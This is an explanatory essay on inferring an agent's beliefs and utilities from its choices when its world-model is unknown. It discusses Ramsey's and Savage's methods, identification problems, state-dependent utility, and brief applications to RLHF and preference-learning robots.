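# Inferring an agent's utilities and probabilities from its behaviour when its world-model is unknown

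## Why one choice fits many combinations of beliefs and goals

Someone who leaves their umbrella at home before a long walk may think rain is unlikely, or may expect rain but dislike carrying an umbrella more than getting wet. A neighbour who sees them walk past cannot tell which. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to infer what an agent (a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that chooses) believes and wants from its behaviour. Choices depend on beliefs and goals together, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choice. What an observer can infer depends heavily on the agent's world-model, which is its own picture of which situations are possible, how likely they are, and what each action leads to. Observers tend to take this part of the agent's beliefs for granted.

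The usual starting point is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also introduces with an umbrella. A state, in this theory, is one way the world might be, as far as it matters to the choice and lies outside the person's control. Here it either rains or stays dry. An act is an option, and the person has two of them, taking the umbrella or leaving it. An outcome is what they end up with, described in every respect they care about, and a utility is a number for how much they value it. Suppose the numbers are these:

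| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying: 0.8 | dry, carrying: 0.8 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 1 |

Let $p$ be the person's subjective probability of rain, meaning their own degree of belief that it will rain. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella yields 0.8 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of $p \times 0 + (1-p) \times 1 = 1-p$. A person who picks the act with the higher expected utility will leave the umbrella only if $1-p$ is at least 0.8. So an observer who knows the utilities and sees the person leave the umbrella can conclude that $p$ is at most 0.2.

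The values 0 for wet and 1 for free are arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 50, the outcomes are worth 60, 58 and 50, but the cut-off for rain is still 0.2. The cut-off is what the person loses by carrying the umbrella divided by what they lose by getting wet, and changing the zero point or the unit doesn't affect that ratio. This is what decision theorists mean when they say that utility is unique only up to zero point and unit.

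The ranking of the outcomes does not by itself determine the choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for carrying one and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

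### A person who thinks the umbrella leaks

The observer's conclusion about rain tacitly assumed that the person expects the umbrella to work. Suppose instead they believe that it leaks nine times in ten when it rains. They could then get wet while carrying an umbrella, an outcome we give a utility of −0.2. If it rains, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = -0.1$, compared with 0 for leaving it. If it stays dry, taking it has a utility of 0.8, compared with 1 for leaving it. Leaving the umbrella is better either way, so this person leaves it even when they are certain of rain.

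The observer still infers a probability of at most 0.2, when the person's actual probability may be 1. The observer had the right utilities for all the outcomes they considered and calculated correctly, but was wrong about what the person thinks an umbrella does. Inspecting the umbrella would not have corrected this mistake, because the umbrella may be sound and the person acts on what they believe about it.

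It helps to put this generally. Let $q$ be the probability, in the person's eyes, that the umbrella leaks if it rains, and let $k$ be the burden of carrying it, which was 0.2 above. Being dry is worth 1 and being wet 0, with $k$ subtracted if the person has the umbrella with them. Then taking the umbrella has expected utility $1 - pq - k$, and the person leaves it whenever

$$p(1-q) \le k.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that it rains and the umbrella holds, the only case in which taking the umbrella affects how wet the person gets. One observed choice therefore gives the observer one inequality with three unknowns. A low $p$, a high $q$ or a large $k$ satisfies it.

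The leak belongs to a different part of the world-model than the chance of rain, and a formula of Leonard Savage's shows where. (Savage, a statistician, is best known for a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from choices.) For Savage, the probability that act $A$ leads to outcome $o$ is

$$P_A(o) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, f_{A,s}(o),$$

where the sum runs over all states $s$, $P(s)$ is the probability of each state, and $f_{A,s}(o)$ is 1 if $A$ produces $o$ in that state and 0 if it does not. An observer who wants to use the formula has to know what is on the agent's list of states, how probable the agent thinks each of them is, and what the agent thinks each act leads to in each state.

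The list can lead to a wrong inference even when the agent has ordinary beliefs about umbrellas. Suppose the person thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and that, if it rains, there is a 0.75 probability that a friend will drive by and pick them up. Without the umbrella, they get wet only if it rains and the friend doesn't appear, which has a probability of 0.15. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.85 and taking it is worth 0.8, so they leave it. An observer whose table has only two columns will again infer that the person's probability of rain is 0.2 or less.

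Savage's $f$ is always 0 or 1, but the leaky umbrella example requires a value of 0.9. Several later philosophers, including David Lewis, let $f$ be a probability, arguing that some acts have no definite result even given the state. If someone refuses a bet on a coin and nobody tosses it, for example, there is no fact about how it would have landed. One could also keep Savage's rule and split rain into two states, one in which the umbrella would hold and one in which it would leak. The boundary between states and consequences is therefore partly a matter of convention. Under either scheme, the observer goes wrong by using a table that is not the agent's.

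### Identification

Whether more data could solve this problem depends on what econometricians call identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts an unknown quantity as identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model, would leave only one possible value for it. "Model" here means the observer's assumptions about how the data arise, not the agent's world-model. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) states the same idea as a requirement that different values of the unknowns lead to different patterns in what one can observe. If they do not, a larger sample does not help.

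The umbrella example fails this test even under quite generous conditions. Suppose the observer watches two people, Ana and Ben, every morning for years, and both fully believe the published forecast, so the observer knows $p$ each day. Ana thinks her umbrella is sound and finds carrying it a burden of 0.2. Ben thinks his leaks half the time, but he minds carrying it only half as much, a burden of 0.1. By the inequality above, each takes the umbrella when the forecast passes $k/(1-q)$, which is 0.2 for both, so they make the same choice every morning. The observer can learn this ratio exactly, but can never learn the burden and the chance of a leak separately.

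*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives an example that affects how economists should interpret experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer. Three care only about their own payoff, and three want to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness. The three types in each group hold different beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half.

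Two of those four are selfish and offer half because they think a smaller offer is too likely to be rejected. A selfish proposer who believes that even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of being accepted offers only a quarter. A fair-minded proposer who thinks that only an offer of the whole sum is certain to be accepted offers two thirds. The reaction the proposer expects from the responder is part of the proposer's world-model, and without knowing it we can infer little about fairness from the offer.

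Whether an agent's utilities and probabilities can be identified from its behaviour also depends on the assumptions the observer is willing to make, such as that people maximise expected utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) describes a man who values money in direct proportion to its amount and thinks a coin is fair, but who dislikes risk so much that he will pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. An observer who assumes he maximises expected utility will infer that he gives heads a probability of 0.1. The man's world-model is sound, and the observer is right about the possible results and payoffs but wrong about how he turns beliefs and values into a choice. So the inference can fail for reasons other than an unknown world-model.

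Watching an agent over time also doesn't automatically reveal how strong its preferences are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is itself still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's mistakes become negligible on average, its behaviour generally reveals only which action it prefers in each state. To learn how the inferior actions compare, the observer needs an agent whose errors are informative, for instance one that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

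### Predicting and helping

As long as circumstances stay the same, an observer can predict what Ana and Ben will do using either explanation, because they behave identically. But if both get a new umbrella that is no heavier than the old one and that they know to be sound, Ana carries on as before, while Ben now takes his whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1. On a morning with a forecast of 0.15, Ben therefore has an umbrella and Ana does not. The two explanations fit every past choice equally well but now give different predictions, and no amount of data on the old umbrellas could have shown the observer which one to use.

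Economists face this problem constantly, since they study past choices largely to predict what people will do under a new policy. The common solution, as Koşar and O'Dea describe it, is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about uncertain events match the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible in most cases. Young people deciding whether to stay in education would have to know how it will affect their earnings, which labour economists with large datasets still disagree about. Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about their goals. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they do not care about earnings.

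Even an observer who knows what people believed when they made their past choices may be unable to predict their choices under a new policy, because the policy may change those beliefs. The observer then also needs to know how the world-model changes. Manski thinks that credible prediction in this case requires understanding how people form expectations, and in 2004 he judged that little was known about it.

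In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tried to change such beliefs. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's comparisons between examples of behaviour. Participants compared pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well and another had watched it drift across lanes and crash. The second group chose the cautious driving more often than the first. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video.

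People who expect a car to make mistakes probably want it to keep a larger margin, though they value speed and safety just as the others do. Their written comments on the car's skills fit this explanation. But a video of a crash might also make people care more about safety for a while, and the comparisons alone are not enough to separate the two effects. Either way, a system that learns from the comparisons while ignoring beliefs will treat the whole shift as a difference in what people want.

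Someone who wants to help needs the right explanation even more than someone who wants to predict. If the walker thinks a sound umbrella leaks, telling them it is sound would help. If they hate carrying it, that information is useless, but a lighter umbrella might be welcome. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2020), in *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception*, studied a similar case among women in southern Mozambique who did not want to become pregnant within the next two years. Here the risk of pregnancy without contraception corresponds to the chance of rain, and a method's effectiveness corresponds to the umbrella's soundness. The women underestimated both the risk and how well hormonal methods work. An observer who assumed that their beliefs were accurate would have had to explain non-use by cost, side effects, a partner's disapproval, or a weaker wish to avoid pregnancy than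 the women reported.

Because Miller and colleagues had asked the women for their beliefs, they could estimate how different kinds of help would affect contraceptive use. Removing every cost, all waiting time and any doubt about supply would raise use by only 1.1 percentage points. Correcting beliefs about pregnancy risk by 25 points, among the women who underestimated it, would raise use by 4.9 points in that group and 1.9 points overall. When the researchers told women that 17 out of 20 become pregnant within a year without contraception, the share of non-users who said they intended to use it rose by 8.2 points. This measured intentions rather than use, but the change was close to what the model had predicted. The model also predicted a gain of 3.6 points if women's expectation that their partners would approve rose by 25 points.

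A machine that misinterprets a person's choice can act against that person's interests. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. This person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers to see it move left. A learning system that knows the true layout, and assumes the person does too, can explain this preference only by supposing that something valuable is on the left. A robot that pursued this inferred goal would head for the left edge instead of the treasure.

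Once we know what the person wrongly believes, the same preference becomes useful evidence. *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a 2018 paper on people who misunderstand the controls they are operating, describes a system that first learns what the user thinks the controls do. It then infers where the user was trying to go and takes the action that actually leads there. This requires a model of the user's beliefs about the controls, but not of why the user wants to get there.

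## What Ramsey's and Savage's methods take as given

An observer can learn much more about an agent by deciding which choices to offer it than by only watching the choices that come along. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how an observer who sets the choices could measure a person's utilities and probabilities separately. His essay, "Truth and Probability", was published posthumously in 1931, and few people discussed it until Savage published a theory with the same aim in 1954. Both methods need the agent and observer to share a description of what is on offer, which they may not do when the agent's world-model is unknown.

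### Ramsey's method

Ramsey took a degree of belief to be, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. The traditional way to measure it was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. According to Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), Ramsey was dissatisfied with this method because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and because some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. So he measured utilities first, using a single event whose probability the observer can establish without knowing any utilities.

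Suppose an observer wants to know how likely Clara thinks rain is tomorrow, and can reward her with theatre passes for one to twelve plays. She prefers a pass for twelve plays to no pass.

The observer first looks for a proposition that Clara doesn't care about in itself and thinks as likely as not. Ramsey called a proposition "ethically neutral" if its truth makes no difference to how much the person values anything else. A coin landing heads will probably do. The observer offers Clara a choice between two bets, one that gives her twelve plays if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and one that does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would want the prize on heads. She is indifferent, so her probability for heads is one half.

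The coin then lets the observer space out her utilities. Suppose Clara is indifferent between "$a$ if heads, $d$ if tails" and "$b$ if heads, $c$ if tails". Both probabilities are one half, so they cancel, and

$$u(a) - u(b) = u(c) - u(d).$$

We can assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting twelve plays. If Clara finds the toss between twelve plays and nothing as good as a four-play pass for certain, four plays have a utility of 0.5. If she finds a toss between twelve plays and four as good as seven for certain, seven plays have a utility of 0.75.

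Now the observer can ask about rain. Clara is offered twelve plays if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and finds this exactly as good as the seven-play pass. Writing $b$ for the better prize, $w$ for the worse one and $m$ for the certain one, her probability of rain is

$$P(\text{rain}) = \frac{u(m)-u(w)}{u(b)-u(w)} = \frac{0.75-0}{1-0} = 0.75.$$

An observer who had skipped the coin and valued passes by the number of plays would have got seven twelfths, or about 0.58.

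The method assumes that Clara maximises expected utility. Ramsey knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but thought it close enough to the truth for his purposes. He also assumed that there is always an outcome exactly halfway between any two others, and that at least one ethically neutral proposition exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) points out that he gave no reason to believe that such a proposition exists. A newer theorem by Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, does not need that assumption.

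A more important assumption here is that Clara believes the offers. Suppose she trusts the observer about the coin but thinks there is a one in five chance that they won't honour the rain bet. The bet is then worth $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ to her, and the observer records her probability of rain as 0.6 instead of 0.75. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty" and could persuade the subject of it. Several philosophers have objected that anyone who came to believe this would change many other beliefs too, including some the experimenter wanted to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to putting a cold thermometer into a hot liquid, which cools the liquid, though normally only slightly. Offering Clara theatre passes probably changes her beliefs very little, but offering to decide whether there will be a war would change them a great deal.

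### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972; first published 1954), Savage starts from a table of states and outcomes, like the one for the umbrella, rather than from a coin. He counts every way of filling in a row as an act. His example is a person finishing an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
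|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The table contains six different outcomes, so there are 36 ways to assign one to each of the two states. The person in the kitchen can choose only three of these assignments, but Savage's theorem uses a ranking of all 36.

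Even a short ranking is hard to infer from observed choices. Savage imagines a man who feels hot and prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, if we offer him the other two, we learn only what he wants in addition to a swim. In a solution Savage attributes to the statistician Allen Wallis, the man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. This works if he thinks the draw has no bearing on anything else he cares about.

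Savage's axioms require the ranking of acts to be complete and free of cycles. The ranking must also obey the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. As an axiom, the principle requires that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

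People sometimes violate Savage's axiom that a preference between two options should not depend on the outcomes they share. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first option, every ticket wins a million dollars. In the second, tickets 1 to 89 win a million, ticket 90 wins nothing and the last ten win five million. Many people take the certain million. But if tickets 1 to 89 win nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the second. The axiom rules out this switch because only the prizes shared by both options have changed. Neth gives this example, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais, as evidence that real people do not always maximise expected utility.

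Another axiom is that tastes do not vary with the state. If the person prefers one outcome to another, they must still prefer it when they learn which event has occurred, unless they consider that event virtually impossible. Savage tests this on someone going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replies that the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit, and that learning where the picnic is doesn't change how the person ranks these outcomes.

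Probabilities come from bets. Savage imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white egg, and offers them a dollar if the egg they choose turns out to be good. He also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the person has no other stake in the answer. If they bet on the brown egg, they think it more likely to be good. Savage also assumes as an axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event they bet on.

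This orders events from less to more probable but doesn't yet give them numbers. To get numbers, Savage needs states that divide the world very finely. For example, if the person firmly believes a coin is fair, they regard all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally likely. If they would rather bet on rain than on a set of 768 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 769 than on rain, their probability of rain is between 0.750 and 0.751. With more tosses, the interval shrinks towards a single number. Utilities then follow as they do for Ramsey. If we set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, an outcome that is exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of the best and a 0.6 chance of the worst has a utility of 0.4.

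Savage concludes that exactly one probability for each event fits the ranking, together with utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. This uniqueness holds only among explanations that use the given states and outcomes and give each outcome the same utility in every state. It also requires a rich set of events. As Gaifman and Liu note, a ranking over just the two states of the omelet example would limit the probability that the egg is rotten but would not usually fix it.

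In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found an easier method by adding lotteries with known odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe the resulting acts as functions that assign to each state a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. The observer can measure utilities with the lotteries alone, and no longer needs to divide the states so finely. But the observer must also assume that the agent believes the stated odds.

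### What the observer must know beforehand

The theorems supply the probabilities, but the observer must already know the rest of the agent's world-model, including the states, the outcomes, and what the agent expects from each act in each state. Savage handles an agent's doubts about what an act would lead to by splitting states. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet uses four states instead of two. This works for the cook, who knows what they are unsure about, but an observer would first have to find out that the cook has this doubt.

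Savage thought his axioms could serve as a crude theory of how people behave, but he wanted them mainly for checking his own decisions for consistency. Someone checking their own decisions can add a state whenever they notice that it matters. We should be careful about extending his confidence in the method to an observer, who can't see which states the agent is considering.

#### Two descriptions of one event

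An agent and an observer can disagree about the states even when they have the same facts. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. The other group read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

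In Savage's framework, "90 live" and "10 die" are the same event, so both groups faced the same pair of acts. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that people in the second group were more afraid of dying early. Listing the states in more detail does not help, because the two descriptions do not differ on any fact about the patients. Savage avoids the problem by considering an ideal person who sees every logical consequence of what they know. He admits that this assumption is odd when someone is uncertain about the digits of $\pi$, which they could in principle work out.

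Blume and colleagues derive the states from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them. Their agent chooses between instructions of the form "if this test is true, do $a$, otherwise do $b$", and may treat two wordings of the same test as unrelated.

#### An agent that draws finer distinctions

Suppose the observer wants to know how likely Clara thinks it is that the mayor will be re-elected, and again offers theatre passes as prizes. Her probability is 0.5. She also thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the challenger, if elected, would close the theatre, which would make every pass worthless. The mayor would keep it open. The observer has never considered this and lists only the two election results, combined with coin tosses.

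For Clara, a pass that would have a utility of 1 at an open theatre is worth 1 if the mayor wins and on average $\tfrac{1}{3}$ if the challenger wins. She therefore much prefers a bet on the mayor. Savage worked out what an observer will infer in such a case. If $g$ and $h$ are two prizes, with $h$ the better one, the probability that fits the agent's choices in the coarse table is

$$Q(B) = P(B) \times \frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)},$$

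where $P(B)$ is the agent's actual probability of event $B$. The fraction compares how much more $h$ is worth than $g$, on average, if $B$ occurs with how much more it is worth overall. For the mayor's re-election this gives $0.5 \times 1 / \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$. The observer is wrong by half of the true value.

Clara's choices don't reveal the observer's mistake. She prefers more plays to fewer whoever wins, and she bets on the mayor whatever the size of the pass, so her ranking satisfies every axiom. The observer even gets the relative utilities of the passes right, which Savage found somewhat surprising. Offering a different prize could expose the mistake. If Clara values book tokens equally whoever wins, she will bet on the mayor when the prize is a pass but be indifferent about which candidate to bet on when the prize is tokens. That would violate the axiom that the prize doesn't affect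 which candidate she prefers to bet on. But an observer who doesn't suspect a problem has no particular reason to try book tokens, and might pick another prize that would also be worth less to her if the challenger won.

Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was remote, though it troubled him that he could not state a usable test for it. His example of a safe case is a drum of numbered lottery tickets, where the number drawn matters to an ordinary person only through the rules of the lottery. That seems right, but elections, illnesses and jobs affect many things at once, and we usually want to know what people believe about events like these.

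#### Describing everything that matters

On Savage's account, people construct the states themselves. The world is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. In principle, a longer list of states does no harm. One could take the whole history of the universe as the world, but Savage thought this too vague to use. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life against every possible state, and said that people cannot plan for every state even for a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, they isolate a small world they can handle, choosing it by judgement and experience. Savage could not give general rules for this choice.

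Blume and colleagues observe that later decision theorists came to treat the states as given in the decision problem. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers of Savage apply his theory everywhere, although Savage restricted it to small worlds.

Savage's reply about the bathing suit suggests that his defenders can answer the theatre example by saying the observer's description was incomplete. If we split the challenger's victory into two states, one with the theatre open and one with it closed, and distinguish a pass to an open theatre from a pass to a closed one, Clara's tastes no longer appear to depend on the election. This reply is correct and shows that nothing is wrong with Savage's mathematics. But it helps only an observer who already knows that Clara is worried about the theatre, and the observer was using the method to find out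 what she believes.

#### Acts that nobody could offer

Savage defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between two constant acts, which yield those outcomes in every state. So there has to be a constant act for each outcome, an assumption that Gaifman and Liu say he needed but never stated. Some of these acts are impossible. In the omelet example, one would produce a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. In Clara's case, one would give her a pass to an open theatre in the state where the theatre is closed. Fuller descriptions of outcomes make this problem worse, because the more a description includes about the circumstances, the fewer states the outcome can occur in.

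Gaifman and Liu also consider a traveller who chooses to fly and finds the flight cancelled. "Arriving by plane" is impossible in that state, yet the traveller has to rank an act that has that outcome there. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. We can ask people to imagine such acts, though it isn't clear what they should imagine. An observer who relies on behaviour can't offer these acts, so Savage's proof uses many rankings that no experiment could produce.

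Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other and each act has only finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the better prize has a utility of 1 and the worse one 0, and the traveller thinks the flight will run with probability 0.8. The observer offers an act in which the traveller arrives by plane if the flight runs and gets the worse prize if it doesn't, so the traveller never has to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight. Suppose the traveller finds this as good as getting the better prize on some event that has probability 0.6 and can occur only if the flight runs, and the worse prize otherwise. Then $0.8 \times u = 0.6$, so arriving by plane has a utility of 0.75.

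This removes most of the impossible acts and greatly reduces what the observer has to know about the agent's outcomes. The two prizes must still be worth the same to the agent in every state, including states the observer has left out. Savage reached a similar conclusion about small worlds, where two outcomes of truly fixed value would be enough to guarantee the right probabilities. He conceded that calling an outcome's value fixed already requires taking the complete picture of the world seriously. In the observer's table, a twelve-play pass and nothing looked like prizes of fixed value.

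## How beliefs and utilities can be exchanged without changing any choice

The observer misjudged Clara's beliefs about the election because the table left out what might happen to the theatre. Now suppose the observer knows every state the agent has in mind and what the agent thinks each act leads to in each state. The observer may still be unable to tell how likely the agent thinks the states are, because the same outcome can be worth more to the agent in one state than in another. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

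Let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. Now pick any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive for the same states. Then

$$p(s)\,u(s,x) = q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is itself a state-dependent utility, which we can call $w(s,x)$. The expected utility of an act $f$ is the sum of these products over all the states, so

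$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\,w(s,f(s)).$$

Every act has the same expected utility under beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$ as under beliefs $q$ and utilities $w$. Agents with either pair therefore make the same choices, whatever acts are available.

For example, suppose Dana is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if she is sick next month and a ticket that pays $300 if she is well. We'll assume that within each state, twice the money is worth twice as much to her. If a dollar is worth the same to her sick or well, then $100p = 300(1-p)$, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that she'll be sick. But perhaps she couldn't work while sick and would have bills to pay, so a dollar would be worth three times as much to her then. In that case she thinks the chance is 50%, since $0.5 \times 3 \times 100 = 0.5 \times 300$.

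Offering her other tickets doesn't help. A ticket that pays $x$ dollars if she is sick and $y$ if she is well has an expected utility of $0.75x + 0.25y$ on the first explanation and $1.5x + 0.5y$ on the second. The second number is always twice the first, so the two explanations agree about every pair of tickets. All that Dana's choices determine is that the odds of sickness, multiplied by how many times more a dollar is worth to her when sick, come to 3. Many combinations satisfy this:

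| Value of a dollar when sick, relative to when well | Probability of sickness |
|---|---|
| one third | 0.9 |
| the same | 0.75 |
| 3 times | 0.5 |
| 27 times | 0.1 |

Savage's method would give 0.75, because his uniqueness result covers only explanations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms don't rule out explanations in which the utility varies by state. They require Dana to prefer more money to less whether she is sick or well, which she does. But they can't require the extra money to matter equally in both cases, because no choice between tickets would show whether it does.

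### Betting on an operation

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops the example into four cases. The husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from how he bets on the operation.

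Suppose he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, and that he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A dollar paid if she survives then counts for twice as much in his choices as a dollar paid if she dies. The decision theorist, using Savage's method, reports that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds. If her death would instead leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would see no point in betting on it, and the decision theorist would report that he is certain she will live. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms in both cases, so the decision theorist cannot detect the mistake from them.

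Other reactions show up in his choices. Suppose he would become more cautious if she died, so that the utility of money would be the square root of the amount. He can bet on her death, or on her surviving and a one-in-five lottery ticket winning, a combination with probability 0.1. With a prize of $100, the bet on survival and the ticket has an expected utility of 10, and the bet on her death has an expected utility of 5. With a prize of $9, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5. His preference between the bets reverses when the prize changes, which violates one of Savage's axioms. In Baccelli's remaining case, the husband would give up worldly things if she died and find money a burden. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which violates another axiom.

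The axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility, but not the kind that only rescales the value of everything in a state. Baccelli concludes that even when an agent satisfies all the axioms, the observer can be sure of very little about the agent's probabilities. If the agent cares what they get in some event, the observer can infer that they give it a probability above zero, but not that they think one event more likely than another.

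It can even be unclear what it would mean for a prize to have the same value in every state. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point with two currencies in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth 100 yen in one state and 150 yen in another, and an agent is indifferent between getting $100 in the first state and $100 in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, the agent thinks the states are equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between 10,000 yen in the first state and 15,000 yen in the second, since these are the same sums. If a yen has the same utility in both states, the agent thinks the first state has a probability of 0.6. An observer who makes the first assumption will therefore attribute different beliefs to the agent than one who makes the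 second, even though both see the same choices.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) calls the assumption that utilities do not vary with the state "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". He studies agents who have ranked only some of the acts, which is also the position of an observer who has seen only some of an agent's choices. In general, a set of state-dependent explanations then fits. Adding the usual axiom that tastes don't vary with the state guarantees that at least one explanation in the set has state-independent utilities, but it doesn't rule out the others.

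Savage answered Aumann much as he had answered the bathing-suit objection, by treating $50 with one's wife dead and $50 with her alive as different outcomes. This brings back the problem of impossible acts. Baccelli adds that on this reply no example could count as state-dependent utility, even though health affects what money is worth to people and insurance economists routinely assume so. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes Savage as admitting that the problem was serious but saying he would live with it "until something better comes along".

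### What else the observer could look at

Economists have since proposed several ways to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. All of them require the observer to know more than how the agent ranks ordinary bets.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler would ask Mr. Smith about lotteries over whole situations, such as a 30% chance that his wife lives and he has $100 and a 70% chance that she dies and he has $50. Because the probabilities are given, he sets his own beliefs aside and his answers depend only on his utilities. If a dollar turns out to be worth twice as much to him with his wife alive, that explains the whole factor of two in his bets, so he must think the two results equally likely. If money turns out to be worthless to him after her death, the observer can't recover his probability of her death but knows why he won't bet on it.

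Nobody can offer a man a lottery over his wife's survival, so he has to imagine choosing between situations whose probabilities conflict with what he believes, and the observer has to trust his answers. Baccelli accepts this drawback, and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. If that is right, we can't fully solve the problem from behaviour alone.

#### Agents who can influence the result

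Jacques Drèze, beginning in 1961, and later Karni studied agents who can affect which state occurs. Baccelli's example is an archer who bets on his own shots. The archer's choice of how to shoot is evidence about what he believes, although his influence seems at first to make his beliefs harder to infer, since he may miss on purpose if he gets paid for missing.

A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose the archer can take a careful shot, which he thinks will hit with probability 0.8, or a hasty one, which he thinks will hit with probability 0.5. The observer finds a careful shot with certain stakes that he considers exactly as good as a hasty shot with other stakes. If we then add $10 to his prize for a careful hit, we have to add $16 to his prize for a hasty hit to keep him indifferent, because $0.8 \times 10 = 0.5 \times 16$. For money paid on a miss, $10 on the careful shot balances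 $4 on the hasty one. Writing $c$ and $h$ for the two probabilities of a hit, the observer learns that

$$c = 1.6\,h \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-c = 0.4\,(1-h).$$

The only solution is $c = 0.8$ and $h = 0.5$. The archer may hardly care about money after a miss, but this doesn't affect the solution, because the observer compares hits only with hits and misses only with misses.

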